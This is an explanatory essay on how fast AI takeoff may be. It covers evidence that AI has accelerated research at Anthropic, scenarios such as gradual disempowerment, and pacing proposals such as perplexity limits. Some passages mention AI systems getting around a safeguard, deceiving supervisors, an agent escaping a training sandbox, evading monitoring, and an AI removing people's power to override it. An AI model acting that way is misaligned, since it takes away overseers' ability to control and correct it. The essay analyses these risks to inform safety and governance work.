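The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

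An index like this can rank models reliably without showing how much better one is than another. A rise from 150 to 155 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as a rise from 140 to 145, and calling progress "twice as fast" assumes the two gains are equal. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, which makes recent scores harder to interpret.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI systems on their own still couldn't contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

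Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety concern, but withholding it also helps Anthropic commercially. METR's access and its willingness to complain about the redactions make the conclusion fairly credible, but readers have to rely more on METR's judgement than on its published data.

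Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have been especially useful here because the prospects for AI-assisted safety research depend heavily on that split.

### What a doubling implies

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, according to a calculation by Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment. Part of the progress comes from adding computing power to training, which AI researchers don't speed up. If software accounts for half of progress and computing power for the other half, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software accounts for two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

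Researchers also need chips for experiments. In Cotra's model, where labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also makes further improvements harder to find, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra arrives at roughly a tenfold speed-up in researchers' work. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

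The agreement is interesting but not very strong evidence, because the tenfold figure depends on the simple model and people are often poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. In July, METR (2026) examined a more concrete number, an eightfold rise in code output among Anthropic's researchers, and found that it fitted two different situations. AI might have made coding at least 23 times as fast while other work held researchers back, or it might have sped up coding much less while extra code was very useful.

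If Cotra is right, ten times as much research labour has made progress about twice as fast. That is a large change in calendar time, but progress sped up far less than labour grew. Another tenfold increase in labour might not have a much larger effect, although Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

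The result still surprised many of the people who study this most closely. Lifland and colleagues, from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, an AI company will be better off with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones.

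Not everyone was so surprised. Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

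Even a continuous takeoff can take people by surprise. Developers who rely on forecasts to decide which safeguards to build next could build them too late, even if each model is only a little better than the last.

### Smooth progress and a loop that has barely begun

The evidence points clearly towards AI progress accelerating over calendar time, at least in programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check. Relative to inputs, general ability has mostly risen smoothly, and nobody has identified a recent model that clearly broke the pattern. This supports DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity for today's methods. It is much weaker evidence for a slow takeoff, because people were doing the research for nearly all of that record.

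Suppose AI systems supply 1% as much research labour as people do, and that their contribution doubles every six months while the human contribution stays the same. After two years, total research labour is about 15% higher than at the start. After four years it is about three and a half times as high, and AI supplies most of it. Someone who studied only the first two years would see a slight rise that could easily be noise, even though AI's contribution doubled at the same rate throughout.

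A history like this also contains very little information about $r$. When people do nearly all the research, progress depends mainly on how many researchers companies hire and how many chips they buy, so the record can look equally smooth whether the loop will later accelerate or fade. The difference becomes large only when AI supplies much of the labour, which may have happened at Anthropic within the past year.

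The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. A company can double its pace of progress by adding a lot of AI labour even if $r$ is below 1, but in that case the benefit will shrink as improvements get harder to find. To settle it, we would need to know whether the speed-up keeps growing as the software improves. Lifland and colleagues' model gives a median date of February 2027 for their AI researcher if they assume only that the speed-up is 1.7 times now. If they also assume that it was 1.2 times in May, which is uncertain, the date moves later because the implied growth is less steep.

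Smooth past progress is also weak evidence against a new paradigm. Chemical explosives improved gradually for centuries before 1945, and a careful study of their progress would have given no hint of nuclear weapons. A record of how language models improve when developers spend more on them can't show what a different kind of AI would do.

Outsiders could learn more about the loop from a series of measurements comparing AI's contribution to research with the software progress that followed. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted these along with other material.

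## Good outcomes in a fast takeoff and bad outcomes in a slow one

Nobody yet knows how fast AI takeoff will be, so it matters whether a good outcome requires a gradual one. There are at least four serious suggestions for how a fast or discontinuous takeoff could go well. There are also several accounts of how a slow, continuous takeoff could end badly, so slow progress may not be good news.

### Alignment from pretraining

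In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing. In 2023, Karnofsky suggested that this could give a model many human-like concepts, including the idea of doing what its supervisor hopes it will do. A fairly small amount of further training might then get the model to act on that idea. The model might instead learn to fool its supervisor, but he thought a roughly human-level system could struggle to get away with this if people ran even basic audits.

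Some readers of his essay went further and argued that values are easier to learn than capabilities. People often write about what they want, so a model can learn values from text, but text is a poor way to learn how to act competently over long periods in a complicated world. A model would therefore understand human values well before it could do much damage. If it had also adopted them by then, its capabilities could rise very quickly without making it dangerous.

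One reply is that understanding people's values is different from caring about them. Another reader pointed out that models trained on human writing learn competitiveness and ambition along with consideration for others. A typical autocrat knows roughly what his subjects want, but developers would need their systems to care about what people want far more reliably than he does. OpenAI's long-running model is a small example of understanding without obeying, since it could explain that it was getting around a safeguard while it did so.

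The conditions have also become less favourable since Karnofsky wrote. Developers then relied mostly on pretraining and used very little reinforcement learning, which he considered a good sign. He guessed that they would later reward models more for the results of long tasks, which would give the models more opportunities to succeed by deceiving people. Developers have since trained models this way on a large scale.

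This kind of alignment doesn't need a slow takeoff and might survive a large capability step, but it requires the dangerous system to be trained in much the same way as its harmless predecessors. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence will come from a new approach, the system may never have learned from human writing in this way.

Developers would also have trouble confirming that it had worked. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes the hopeful position as one where people never find a solution that justifies confidence, but the AI systems turn out to be aligned anyway. If this happened in a fast takeoff, it would be a counterexample to the claim that every good outcome needs gradual progress. But nobody could responsibly plan on such luck, because people would find out whether the system was aligned only after building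 it.

### More copies instead of smarter ones

AI research might mostly reduce the computing power needed to run AI systems. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that matches a good human professional, and its AI researchers make the software a thousand times as efficient within a year. The company could then run 100 million copies on the same chips. Together they would do far more work, but each copy would be no more capable than a system people had already tested.

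Karnofsky thinks such an explosion in numbers would be easier to handle than an explosion in ability. But in a footnote to *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he says an explosion in ability seems more likely to him, though he finds it hard to judge.

That suspicion is reasonable. A developer that can run a thousand times as many copies usually also has the resources to train a better model, and many of those 100 million copies would be looking for ways to do it. Human-level systems would stay the most capable only if every leading developer chose not to build something smarter, or if smarter systems turned out to be much harder to build than cheaper ones.

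Running many copies of an AI can also be dangerous in itself, because the copies share the same flaws. If a copy does something seriously harmful once in every million working days, 100,000 copies will do so about once every ten days, and 100 million copies about 100 times a day.

This scenario could count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, since world output might double within a year, but on Bostrom's definition takeoff would hardly have started, because no system would be far beyond human ability. People would have the small capability steps that all three routes need because ability had hardly risen, so the scenario doesn't show that they could cope with a fast rise in ability.

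### A leader with time to spare

A company far ahead of its rivals can stop to check its systems without losing its lead. Astral Codex Ten links this to fast takeoff. If one project builds transformative AI well before anyone else, sensible staff can do everything right without first lobbying governments. In a slower takeoff, many companies and countries will have powerful AI at once, so safety depends more on public and corporate policy. One reader of Karnofsky's 2023 essay doubted that slow takeoff is best, since more people would probably have to coordinate.

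Karnofsky has written two success stories, one with a relatively gradual takeoff and the other with a more discontinuous takeoff. Both rely on a leading AI company and an organisation that monitors AI projects making a lot of good choices. His *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* explains what those choices might be, using two hypothetical organisations. Magma is a company that expects to build transformative AI within a year and leads its rivals by six months to two years. IAIA is an international agency that tracks dangerous projects and can censure them or shut them down.

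Magma first works on alignment, protects its models from theft and makes deals with other companies, which could include mergers. Once it is confident that some of its systems are powerful and safe, it uses them to help align stronger ones and to reduce the risk that someone else causes a catastrophe. Karnofsky hopes that trust in safe systems will attract customers and money, and that a small advantage for cautious developers will keep growing.

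In this scenario, Magma's lead gives it the time that a slow takeoff would otherwise have provided. If AI systems make research ten times as fast, Magma can do about five years of research at the old pace in six months. The *Playbook* also suggests that a lead of several months could produce very strong demonstrations of danger, which would be useful even if AI couldn't automate alignment research.

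But Magma still needs a period with useful and reasonably safe AI assistants. If AI jumped past that level, Magma would have only human research to rely on for the remaining months. A leader might cope with a discontinuity if it sees the jump coming and can approach it in smaller steps. In most versions of the story, progress is still gradual, because the leader chooses to go slowly and its lead allows it to.

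Magma's lead also has to last, because the race starts again if a rival steals its model in the first week. Karnofsky thinks that companies could make theft take months, and that a thief might not get the full benefit of a stolen model without the tools and working methods built around it. He also assumes that Magma and IAIA both mean well, act competently and see each other that way, which he calls a relatively rosy set-up.

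### A halt before takeoff

If governments stopped advanced AI development everywhere while AI was still weaker than people, takeoff wouldn't start, so its speed wouldn't matter yet. Researchers could spend decades on alignment without having to keep up with new systems.

Karnofsky treats worldwide suppression as a drastic measure for when milder ones can't prevent a catastrophe. An agency such as IAIA could then recommend that governments stop dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military force. He doesn't think this necessarily requires a treaty, since the United States has previously imposed rules on other countries without their agreement. But he warns that approaching a government requires care, because officials might respond by trying to deploy the most advanced AI before their rivals do.

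Somebody has to persuade governments before takeoff begins for a halt to come in time, so the evidence must come from systems below human level, such as the models that entered real organisations' networks in 2026. A halt therefore depends on useful warnings during the run-up to takeoff, which could be long and gradual even if takeoff itself would have lasted a week. This still requires time, but it is a weaker requirement than a gradual takeoff.

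The prospect of a sudden jump in AI capabilities might even make a halt easier to agree on. People can argue about whether to switch on a particular machine, as they did before the first nuclear test, whereas a series of small steps may never include an obvious point at which to refuse. But governments would have to believe the jump was coming before anyone had seen one.

Takeoff could still be fast after the halt ended, and people's chances would depend on what researchers had learned during it. A fast takeoff might be survivable if they had found an alignment method that worked for much stronger systems. Otherwise, people would face the same problem later.

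A good outcome therefore doesn't strictly require a gradual takeoff, although most of these alternatives still involve small steps or extra time in some other form. The optimists have a weaker case that a gradual takeoff is enough to produce a good outcome.

### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, who wrote *Continuity Assumptions*, and several colleagues described one way a gradual takeoff could end badly in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). Companies and governments need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, which gives people some influence over them. If AI does more of this work, the organisations that rely on it most will tend to outcompete the others and will have less reason to care what people want. Eventually people might be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit and colleagues, quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). This could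 happen without any AI system rebelling or anyone intending it.

A bank, for instance, might let AI approve loans because it is quicker and makes fewer mistakes. Other banks would do the same to keep their customers, and after some years hardly anyone who understands lending would still work at any of them. The bank's directors could still legally overrule the AI, but they would no longer know when to do so or how to run the business without it.

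*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that the process could begin before AI systems compete with people directly. Teams of people and AI assistants would probably come first. If those teams outcompete people working alone, but the people in them let the AI steer their work away from their own values, a growing amount of important work will serve those values badly.

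This differs from the failures that the three routes are meant to prevent. Every AI system in the example could do exactly what its developers intend, so iterative alignment and AI-assisted safety research might both have succeeded. Warning signs may not help, because there is no accident to investigate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that people may not detect subtle losses of control until they have given up their authority.

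A gradual loss of human influence would be easy to miss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts people's effective influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). If influence starts at 1 and people lose 5% of what remains each year, it falls to 0.60 after ten years, 0.21 after thirty and 0.08 after fifty, but no single year looks much worse than the one before.

The paper acknowledges that such a scale has limits. A single number doesn't show which people have influence or which decisions they can still contest. A low score at one moment doesn't prove that the loss is permanent, since people might still have realistic ways to regain control. People could also remain numerous and prosperous while losing influence, so some might not consider the outcome bad until they wanted to change something.

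*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the same result could occur without competition. A single AI system designed to protect people's welfare could rationally bring it about, because people's ability to override the AI is an obstacle to almost any plan it might have, and people can be well off without that ability. This would be a problem even for the well-meaning leader in Karnofsky's scenario.

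People might resist before things went that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit's, for assuming that the process continues uninterrupted. In one account it examines, people hand decisions to AI systems and never challenge them. The criticism is reasonable, because people do form unions, vote and go on strike, and most Americans already thought in 2026 that AI was developing too fast. But resistance works best while companies and governments still depend on the people resisting.

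People may also have longer to resist than Kulveit and colleagues fear. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at predictions used for consequential decisions, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Most of the systems that make these predictions rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A major reason is safety, since complicated models are hard to test for every situation they will encounter.

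This is good evidence that organisations can be slow to hand over important decisions. It is less reassuring about lightly regulated industries, where a company that waits may lose its customers. Slow adoption delays people's loss of influence and gives them more time to decide which powers they want to keep, but it doesn't prevent the loss unless they use that time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest identifying the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised and testing what could keep people from crossing them.

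### Competition among AI systems

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a more dramatic argument for the same conclusion. The post grants optimists that superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, that experiments on near-human systems are reasonably informative about stronger ones, and that defensive technology stops attempts at a sudden intelligence explosion. But it also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority controls the world.

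Under those assumptions, the post's author guesses that most biological humans will die, or lose much of what makes them human, 10 to 80 years later, and considers 80 years very unrealistic. The author expects this because of natural selection among digital minds, which are easy to copy and modify and so will be of many kinds. Those that care more about acquiring resources will tend to have more successors. Eventually they will use up the free resources in the solar system, and what people own will become worth taking.

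Suppose 1% of AI systems put expansion first, and their numbers grow 10% more in each generation than those of the other systems. They make up about 9% of the population after 24 generations, about half after 48 and more than 99% after 100. Reaching half therefore takes about 48 years if a generation lasts a year, but only about 48 weeks if it lasts a week.

A smooth rise in ability doesn't prevent this, and a rise that looks slow to people could contain a great many AI generations. The post adds that well-intentioned AI systems may not protect people for long. It compares them with empires whose citizens often had decent values at home but still took land from weaker peoples who were in the way.

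AI systems that cared about people might see the problem coming and agree to prevent it. The post accepts that this would be a solution, but argues that they would have to act early, while still dominant. In the example, they start with 99% of the population, so they would be in a strong position if they could coordinate. Superintelligent systems would presumably be better at coordinating than people, which makes the prediction of disaster less certain than the post's title suggests. The post also expresses a lot of uncertainty.

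Another commenter defended muddling through, arguing that nobody can plan so far ahead. In the commenter's example, someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have designed a path to a permanently good future, and would probably have made things worse by trying. The author partly agreed, and thought people might plausibly muddle through until they found long-term safeguards. The remaining argument is that people need to find those safeguards at some point, and that a smooth takeoff doesn't provide them.

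### A decisive lead in a smooth takeoff

A continuous takeoff could also leave one company or country in charge. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the group behind *AI 2027*, argued that a soft takeoff could still give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. He assumed AI would transform the world much as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Global progress could then be smooth while one project stayed well ahead.

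A fixed lead becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up, because it represents more research. A six-month lead equals five years of research at the old pace if research becomes ten times as fast, and fifty years if it becomes a hundred times as fast. In Cotra's example, a country's six-month lead brings it far better weapons.

However, leads may shrink as progress speeds up. Rivals catch up by hiring people, studying products and stealing secrets, and AI could speed up at least some of this. If rivals also caught up ten times as fast, a six-month lead would shrink to about 18 days, equal to six months of research at the old pace. The leader would also need factories and time to build its new weapons, and a rival with nuclear weapons might threaten to use them before the new ones were ready.

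Keeping the best systems inside the company would give rivals less to study and make catching up harder, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger. But Kokotajlo's argument gets weaker as takeoff gets slower. If takeoff lasts twenty years and research is only twice as fast as now, a six-month lead equals a year of research at today's pace, which is seldom decisive. His argument is a good reason not to rely on continuity alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a takeoff lasting decades would keep power spread out.

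A decisive lead needn't end badly, since its holder could use it to prevent others from building dangerous systems and then give it up. This is close to what Karnofsky hopes Magma would do. Such a lead would let a careful company take its time, but a less scrupulous company could use it to impose its will. Karnofsky expects that even after people have dealt with misaligned AI, some individuals and governments may try to use advanced technology to seize power and lock in a bad world.

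### What people would still disagree about

Shlegeris's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* distinguishes two arguments for certain doom. A slow takeoff would undermine only the one that depends on superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's.

A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, points out that several years of roughly human-level AI would make the world "crucially different" by the time anyone built something far more capable. Shlegeris expects researchers in that world to be much more used to AI systems that take unintended and noticeably harmful actions. The other argument is that such changes won't be enough to save anyone, so it already allows for them. Shlegeris complains that the book contains almost nothing to support this argument.

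In a later online discussion, Shlegeris said he understood Yudkowsky to believe that people would fail even if they had a ten-year pause with AGI available to help them align superintelligence. Few people who worry about AI expect conditions that favourable. If Shlegeris has described this view correctly, hardly any evidence about takeoff speed would change Yudkowsky's conclusion.

Another participant thought this overstated Yudkowsky's pessimism. In this participant's view, Yudkowsky would still bet on failure but would give people noticeably better odds. His main worries would be that researchers might not do the work needed to keep AI under control for that long, and that they would also have to solve some difficult philosophical problems about what they were trying to build. AI companies don't seem to be working on such problems.

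The participant thought it about 60% likely that people need to solve such problems and can only partly hand them to AI, so much of the thinking has to happen in sequence. If so, ten years could be too short, however many AI researchers were available. If alignment depends mostly on experiments and careful engineering, ten years of AI labour would help enormously. The two sides could disagree about this even if they agreed on every date in a forecast.

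They also drew different practical conclusions. Shlegeris argued that even if there were a 15% chance that making AI safe would take a very long time, it could make sense to concentrate on the other 85% of cases, where less ambitious measures might work. He thinks people can reduce the danger substantially by changing how AI companies behave, without relying mainly on governments. The other participant doubted that a few careful companies could stop the rest from being reckless.

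These two sides would disagree much less if they learned that takeoff would be fast. A short takeoff from a world like today's would remove most of the opportunities that Shlegeris's optimism depends on. But others would remain hopeful, including people who expect pretraining to produce good values and those who, like Shah, see no compelling argument that AI systems will have catastrophic goals by default.

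If everyone learned that takeoff would be slow, they would then argue about how people would use the time and whether alignment is enough. Shlegeris thinks people might hand over control, deliberately or not, to systems much less capable than the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Someone who worries mainly about that could be convinced that takeoff will last thirty years and still expect it to end badly.

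## Whether takeoff can be slowed on purpose

Takeoff speed depends partly on how hard the next improvements in AI are to find, which no company controls. But companies do decide how many chips to buy, how large a capability step to take and how much research to hand over to AI systems, and governments can restrict all of these. The three routes therefore depend partly on choices that people haven't made yet.

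### Starting early

One way to make takeoff slower may be to start it sooner. In a footnote to OpenAI's 2023 statement of its plans, Altman wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning AGI arrives soon but takes a long time to become far more capable. One of his reasons was that starting sooner would leave a smaller compute overhang, which is the computing power that exists but isn't being used to build or run the most capable AI.

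Suppose the world's stock of chips doubles every year, and somebody discovers how to build human-level AI when there are enough chips to run 10,000 copies. If the discovery came five years later, there would be enough for 320,000. An intelligence explosion would then start with 32 times as many AI researchers.

Two writers outside OpenAI, neither of them fully convinced, tried to state the argument as strongly as they could. Their version has four steps:

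1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, because safety work and governments can keep up and developers can use each generation of systems to help align the next.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow and continuous if AGI comes soon. Less unused computing power is waiting, and coordination is easier while there are only a few leading laboratories, all of them Western and most of them worried about the risks.
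3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and lawmakers tend to respond to things that already exist.
4. People can get through such a takeoff safely, because developers can coordinate once systems are clearly dangerous, and AI can help with alignment.

The writers accept that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but they think a slow takeoff is less likely if people wait.

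That second step is the most doubtful. One reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a company can't choose a slow takeoff. It can only choose to start early and may get a fast takeoff anyway. Another reader noted that chip production relies on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so governments could slow the growth of hardware instead of letting companies race to use the hardware up. A later research note, which compares worlds where AI automates AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045, assumes the opposite of the second step. It says that a later takeoff would probably be slower, and that a late intelligence explosion would be more likely to depend on making chips.

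The third step depends on how months before takeoff trade off against months during it. One reader guessed that better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to progress. Chips keep improving during a pause in AI development, so a six-month pause now would shorten takeoff by about three months. On that estimate, starting early is worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is more valuable than two months before it. That may well be true for experiments on powerful systems, but it seems much less likely for training safety researchers or drafting laws, which people can do in advance.

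A defender of acceleration put rough numbers on the dispute. If takeoff will be fast whatever companies do and alignment is hard, acceleration lowers the odds of survival from 1% to 0%. If unused computing power matters a lot and alignment is only tricky, acceleration might raise the odds from 5% to 50%. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would favour acceleration, since it raises the average from 3% to 25%. But that gain depends almost entirely on the guess that acceleration could make survival ten times as likely in the second case, which critics doubt.

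MacAskill made a more tentative version of the argument in 2025, saying he often changed his mind about whether faster AI development was good but leaned towards thinking it mildly good. He argued that an intelligence explosion that started with fewer chips would be more drawn out and wouldn't go as far on software alone, and that society would recognize the danger earlier. He thought it would have been good if researchers had reached human-level algorithmic efficiency at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, because progress would then have depended on building computers, which is slower and easier to control than improving software. He also said that how people govern an intelligence explosion matters much more than when it happens, and one critic replied that nobody is governing it.

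### What more chips have done to the argument

The growth in computing power since 2023 has probably weakened the case for starting early. Companies bought enormous numbers of chips because AI models had become useful, so early success in AI helped create the computing power that an early start was meant to avoid.

Companies may also be able to train much larger models on the chips they already have. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Running at 40% of capacity, 100,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations a second would do that much work in about 29 days. Most of a large company's chips are busy serving customers or running experiments,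 but the company could move many of them to a much bigger training run or use them to run AI systems that do research.

This is a particular problem for MacAskill's version, because he expected a shortage of chips to hold back a software-only explosion. His other reason has more support, since the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 drew attention to the danger while AI systems were still too weak to do irreversible damage. Nobody can know how takeoff would have gone if companies had waited, but the argument is a much weaker reason to speed up now than it was in 2023.

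### A shared limit on perplexity

Developers could also agree to slow takeoff directly. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal would instead limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and require safeguards before each increase. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the proposal isn't to stop development.

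Their suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$ to the $n$ words that actually come next, then

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same perplexity as a random guess among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Real models predict fragments of words, and researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which is also lower for better models.

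Pachocki had proposed this measure about a week earlier. He wants laboratories to agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one such metric. He quotes a commentator who thinks it is directionally much better than computing power, because AI research is speeding up largely through more efficient use of chips. McCandlish's figure supports this, since a ceiling of $10^{26}$ operations per model wouldn't have stopped most of the Claude models of 2026.

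In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own pretraining losses in return. But he listed three drawbacks, the first being that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model later learns from reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3, but Anthropic's internal capability score is 137 for GPT-4.5 and 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another comparison, in which GPT-4o had about the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

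Kaplan's second objection is that laboratories could easily game the measure by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. A single probability of zero makes perplexity infinite in the formula above, so this model would get the worst possible score but might still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have more trouble with a laboratory that changed how it divides text into fragments, or what it trains the model to predict, because it may be unclear whether this counts as cheating.

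The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So a limit meant to give developers more time for iterative alignment could also create more alignment problems.

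In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, capability scores at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which is far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

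Half speed would still help a lot. If time horizons slowed in proportion, they would double about every 6.9 months, close to their pace before 2025, instead of every 3.6. If a legislature took eighteen months to pass a law, time horizons would grow roughly sixfold in that time instead of 32-fold.

A perplexity limit mainly affects calendar speed. Raising it a little at a time would also keep capability steps small, but leaving it fixed for years could make the next step larger. Suppose pretraining methods become three times as efficient each year, and laboratories keep discovering improvements that a two-year limit prevents them from using. When the limit ends, a laboratory could apply methods that are nine times as efficient in a single generation. Larsen and colleagues call this backlog an overhang, and it creates much the same danger as the unused chips in the argument for starting early.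 As the backlog grew, laboratories would have more to gain from breaking the agreement, and the unused methods would become more valuable to thieves.

Larsen and colleagues would therefore also like to limit progress in pretraining methods. Even without that, they think a perplexity limit would be worth having if a reasonable third party judged compliance. The backlog makes a limit harmful overall only if the faster progress later outweighs the time people gain now. This seems right. However, they also think existing models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

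Any laboratory outside an agreement to slow down could carry on as before, and one inside it could break it in private. The figures Kaplan published include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic hasn't released, and the November one is well ahead of its best public model, according to 机器之心. Outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to publish the figures.

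### Limits on AI that builds AI

A developer could stay within a perplexity limit while AI systems took over more and more of its research. Kaplan wants developers to avoid letting AI systems build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight. He suggests tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, how capable models are after all their training, and how well they can evade monitoring.

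In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Since Anthropic expects one, it can't easily treat an intelligence explosion as a remote possibility, and outsiders have good reason to ask what it will do differently.

But meeting the threshold doesn't by itself limit how large the next jump in capability is or how quickly it comes. It could slow Anthropic down only if the company made further development wait for better safeguards, and Anthropic can change its own policy. Other laboratories don't have to do anything in response.

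Anthropic seems to want to slow down mainly if others do too. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these numbers to change if laboratories coordinate on pacing. It also plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check the figures. This would make it harder for Anthropic to secretly break an agreement to limit automated research. Other laboratories could be more willing to sign such an agreement if they all accepted similar checks.

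Congress could make such a limit compulsory. The magazine Reason reported in November 2026 that Casar, who co-sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, had called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. An effective ban would mainly limit how fast AI advances in calendar time. If AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues estimate, removing its contribution would slow progress by about 41%. The ban would have a much larger effect if it prevented a larger speed-up later. It would do little to prevent large jumps in capability, because a developer could still multiply its computing power a hundredfold between generations, and human researchers could still discover a new paradigm.

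Lawmakers would also have to decide what to ban. Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write most kinds of code. A strict ban could make that illegal, while a loose one might allow everything short of a fully automated laboratory. A strict ban would also rule out much AI-assisted safety research unless it made an exception, which companies could exploit by describing a good deal of their capabilities research as safety research.

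Defectors would be hard to catch. Governments can see a new data centre being built, but from outside, chips running automated researchers look much like chips serving customers. An American law also wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. A worldwide ban on automated research might need less surveillance than a complete halt, but inspectors would have to look inside companies as well as count their chips.

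### Agreeing in time

Pacing could give the three routes the time they need. But people need time to agree on it, and usually something to convince them first. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 only after an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox. Constantin reports that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that industry leaders, including Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that month that AI development needed to slow down, but that this was harder to put into practice.

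The industry may not have long to agree on shared safety standards. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and in September The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calculated that this left about eighteen months. The hypothetical legislature needed that long to pass its law. More than two of the eighteen months had passed when Altman and Brockman published a proposal with no first limit and nobody to enforce it.

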